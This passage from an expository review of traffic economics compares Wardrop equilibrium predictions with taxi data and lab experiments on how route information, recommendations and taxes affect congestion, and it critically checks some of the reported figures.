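| Quickest in actual traffic (Wardrop) | 38.2% | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| Lowest marginal time (system optimum) | 26.3% | 0.83 | 0.60 |

Wardrop's rule predicts individual routes no better than the assumption that drivers ignore traffic, but it predicts the loads much better than either alternative. Deviations in different directions partly cancel out, and many different patterns of routes produce the same loads, as in the trip over the bridge.

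The test is easier to pass than it may seem because the predicted and actual loads share the same starting points and destinations, so even the rule for empty roads has a fit of 0.75. The test uses observed travel times, so it does not show that a planner could have predicted those times from cost functions. Marginal times are hard to estimate, which may partly explain the poor result for the optimum.

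Chen, Chen and Chen (2023) found larger departures from equilibrium in another study of taxis, *Understanding User Equilibrium States of Road Networks using Big Trajectory Data*, which used a month of records from 10,790 taxis in Wuhan. For each pair of places, they calculated the relative gap, which is how much longer trips took on average than the quickest route, as a fraction of the quickest route's time. At equilibrium the gap is zero. In a typical peak hour it was below 5 per cent for only 12.3 per cent of pairs, and above 50 per cent for 26.8 per cent. Over the whole network it was 34 per cent.

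The gap in Wuhan depended most on how much the alternative routes differed in length, then on differences in speed and the number of traffic lights. Taxi drivers may care about these features as well as time. Taxis also differ from other traffic, so neither Chinese study is conclusive about how commuters behave.

### News about today's conditions

Rapoport and colleagues tested whether public information can make people worse off, as theory predicts. Participants chose between two routes whose capacities varied, with or without information about the day's conditions, and were paid according to their travel costs. The results supported the theory, under which this information can raise total cost when the two capacities vary together but lowers it when they vary independently.

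Before running the experiment, Rapoport and colleagues reworked the model for a finite number of players. The number of players changes the effect of news in the snow example, in which costs rise with the square of the load and three times as steeply on snowy days. News raises the average cost by 0.042 with a continuum of drivers but by only 0.026 with 20 drivers. In the 20-driver equilibrium, 15 drivers take road 1 without news. With news, all 20 take it on dry days and 13 take it on snowy days.

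Swings like those in Bonn, where the standard deviation was about 9 per cent of the group, could hide such a small effect. The same variation around the 15 to 5 split would raise the average cost without news by about 0.05, twice the predicted harm from news. To detect the paradox, an experimenter needs either many groups or cost functions for which the predicted difference is larger than the noise.

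*Information impacts on route choice and learning behavior in a congested network*, by Lu, Gao and Ben-Elia (2011), examines two kinds of information. Participants chose routes on a network where incidents sometimes reduced capacity. Telling them about an incident during the trip made travel times shorter and more reliable. Telling them afterwards how long the other routes had taken had the opposite effect. The best arrangement was therefore to report incidents but not the travel times on routes participants had not taken.

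This result seems to contradict the Bonn experiment, in which showing both times slightly reduced the swings, but the designs differ. Lu, Gao and Ben-Elia added random incidents, and information about the other routes seems to have made people more willing to take risks. The travel times also depended on the flows in the previous round, so participants' choices did not affect their own travel times in the current round.

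### News about past traffic

Many apps and websites show how busy a road or restaurant usually is. This information doesn't reveal a hidden state, but it may help people predict what others will do. In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, Noussair and Qiao (2025) gave such information to none, half or all of the members of groups of six.

The cost of route a was the number of people on it, and the cost of route b was twice the number on it, the same proportions as the main road and the side road in earlier examples. At equilibrium four people take route a, two take route b, and everyone's cost is 4. This is also the system optimum, so information can do harm only while people are still adjusting. If one person is on the wrong route, the average cost rises from 4 to 4.5.

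Informing everyone made the groups less efficient at first. After people had gained experience, groups in which some or all members had the information did better than groups in which nobody had it. Stopping the experiment early would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the value of the information.

One possible explanation is that informed people all rush to the route that was cheaper last time. In *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025), Noussair and Qiao simulate this with a learning model in which people become more likely to choose a route that would have given them a higher payoff. A parameter sets how strongly they respond. When it is set to minimize average cost over 40 rounds in each case, that cost is 4.59 with nobody informed, 4.09 with half informed and 4.12 with everyone informed.

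In simulations, a person's benefit from being informed falls quickly as others become informed. The only informed member of a group can save more than 1.5 a round, but a person who joins two other informed members saves at most 0.02, and one who joins three or more saves nothing. In the accident example, too, informed drivers lost their advantage once about a quarter of all drivers were informed.

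The real groups behaved somewhat differently from this model. How often they over-reacted or under-reacted to a cost difference depended only slightly on how many members had information. Noussair and Qiao therefore favour "small sample" models, in which people base each choice on a few past rounds instead of adjusting step by step to the latest one. Suppose route b was cheaper in 40 per cent of past rounds. A person who recalls three of those rounds at random has a 35 per cent chance of picking at least two in which b was cheaper. People with different samples then choose differently, and they keep switching even when nothing has changed.

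Information about the past may also have no effect. In *Road Traffic Congestion and Public Information*, Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2008) asked participants to choose when to leave for a common destination beyond a bottleneck. Travel costs were close to the prediction however much participants knew about past departures, and whether the relative cost of delay was low or high. A learning model with no free parameters, in which people repeat choices that have earned high payoffs, described their behavior best.

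Drivers on real roads make some use of past travel times. In *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information* (2020), participants chose repeatedly between two routes for each of five trips, after learning the average time on each route and how much it varied. The information made their choices about 10 per cent more rational on average. A few informed drivers hardly change the traffic, so this result is better evidence about the first users of an app than about what happens when everyone uses it.

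### Recommendations and a tax

In theory, private recommendations can do better than any public signal. *Persuade or Price?* (Wen Lu, 2025) compared private recommendations with a tax in an experiment with 170 people, who played in groups of five that changed every round. Box A paid 30 points in a good state and 10 in a bad one, and the two states were equally likely. Box B paid 30 − 5X points when X people chose it. If nobody knows the state, Box A pays 20 on average and Box B also pays 20 when two people choose it, so it is an equilibrium for two people to choose Box B. The group earns most if nobody chooses Box B in the good state and two people choose it in the bad one.

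After ten rounds without intervention, half the participants played ten rounds with recommendations. In the good state, everyone was advised to choose Box A. In the bad state, two randomly chosen people were advised to choose Box B and three to choose Box A. The other participants instead paid a tax of 5 points for choosing Box B, which should have reduced the number of people choosing it to one in either state.

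| Policy | State | Entrants, first ten rounds | Entrants, with the policy | Prediction with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | Good | 1.90 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Recommendations | Bad | 1.73 | 2.49 | 2 |
| Tax | Good | 1.85 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Tax | Bad | 2.00 | 1.38 | 1 |

People followed 75 per cent of the recommendations, but more of them entered in the bad state than was optimal. Some of this excess would occur even if people disobeyed at random. Three people are advised to stay out and two to enter, so if a quarter of each group disobeyed, 2.25 people would enter on average. The actual number was higher because people disobeyed the advice to stay out more often (27 per cent) than the advice to enter (19 per cent).

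Lu attributes the excess to strategic gambling, in which people advised to choose Box A enter Box B because they expect others to comply and leave it uncrowded. Disobeying this advice lowered people's average earnings. Someone advised to choose Box A should put the probability of the good state at 62.5 per cent. If everybody else complied, choosing Box A would earn 22.5 points on average and entering Box B 21.25. Given how often other people actually entered, Box B earned only about 17.7.

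Lu also reports that recommendations lowered average group earnings from 92.8 to 87.3 points, while the tax raised them from 93.0 to 95.7. These figures do not fit the entry numbers. With both states equally likely, the stated payoffs and the averages and standard deviations of entry imply that average earnings rose from about 95 to 101 points with recommendations and from about 96 to 101 with the tax, before subtracting tax payments. By this calculation, the two policies did about equally well, and both fell short of the 110 points that full compliance with the recommendations would have earned.

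In the first ten rounds, entry was almost the same in the good and bad states, and Lu concludes that participants ignored information about the state. But they may not have had that information, because Lu writes in one place that the state was on the screen before people chose, and in another that they learned it only afterwards. If they could not see it before choosing, the theory predicts equal entry, and the average of 1.87 entrants is close to the equilibrium of two.

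### From small groups to a continuum

Group size matters especially for Lu's recommendations, because they would not work in a continuum. A member of a group of five who enters Box B lowers the box's payoff by 5 points, whereas a single agent in a continuum has no effect on it. If everybody else followed the recommendations, such an agent would expect 30 points from Box B in the good state and 20 in the bad one, or 26.25 on average, and would therefore ignore advice to choose Box A. If nobody entered Box B in the good state, agents would follow that advice only if four fifths of the population entered in the bad state, which is the outcome under full disclosure.

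The experiment therefore tests an equilibrium of five players, not the Bayes correlated Wardrop equilibrium of the theory. Participants who ignored their own effect on Box B, as drivers on a busy road reasonably do, would have had a reason to disobey the advice. This could explain some of the entry even if those participants were not gambling on other people's mistakes. A test of advice for large populations should use a rule that agents would follow even if they had no effect on the load.

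Group size matters less in the experiments on the equilibrium split, because the predicted split for 18 or six people is the same as the Wardrop split. Participants have a stronger reason to stay on their route than drivers in a city. At the equilibrium of the Bonn experiment, a person who switched would lose 2 or 3 units of time, whereas an agent with no weight would lose nothing. The swings persisted despite this incentive.

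Whether these fluctuations would persist in a large population depends on their cause. If people switch independently, a standard deviation of 9 per cent of the group among 18 people falls to about 0.9 per cent among 1,800. But if everyone reacts to the same report, the fluctuations do not shrink as the population grows. Suppose the main road carries 70 per cent of traffic when its equilibrium share is two thirds, and a tenth of drivers on the slower road switch each day. The main road's share falls to 63 per cent the next day and returns to about 67 per cent the day after, whether the population is a thousand or a million. Among these experiments, only Ziegelmeyer and colleagues tested group size directly. They found that coordination was no worse with four times as many drivers, although even their larger groups were tiny compared with a city.

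In the Bonn experiment and in the network of eight routes, coordination was the main difficulty. Nobody could know which 12 people should take the main road, but on average the right number did. A continuum model predicts the load on each route, not who takes it, so this kind of failure has little effect on the accuracy of its predictions, though it makes journeys longer in small groups. The Shenzhen data are consistent with similar deviations cancelling out among many drivers.

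Mistakes that people share do not cancel out, so if most drivers expect too much traffic on a road, its load stays below the equilibrium however many drivers there are. The contrary responders in Bonn and the small samples of Noussair and Qiao suggest that people form beliefs about others differently from what the theory assumes. Some people in Lu's experiment also failed to choose the better option given what others did, but the data do not show whether they misjudged the others or miscalculated the payoffs.

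Travellers who reason better about others' choices may still not reach the Wardrop equilibrium. *Cognitive Hierarchy in Day-to-Day Network Flow Dynamics* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) models travellers who differ in how they anticipate other people's choices. The model has several steady states, only one of which is the Wardrop equilibrium.
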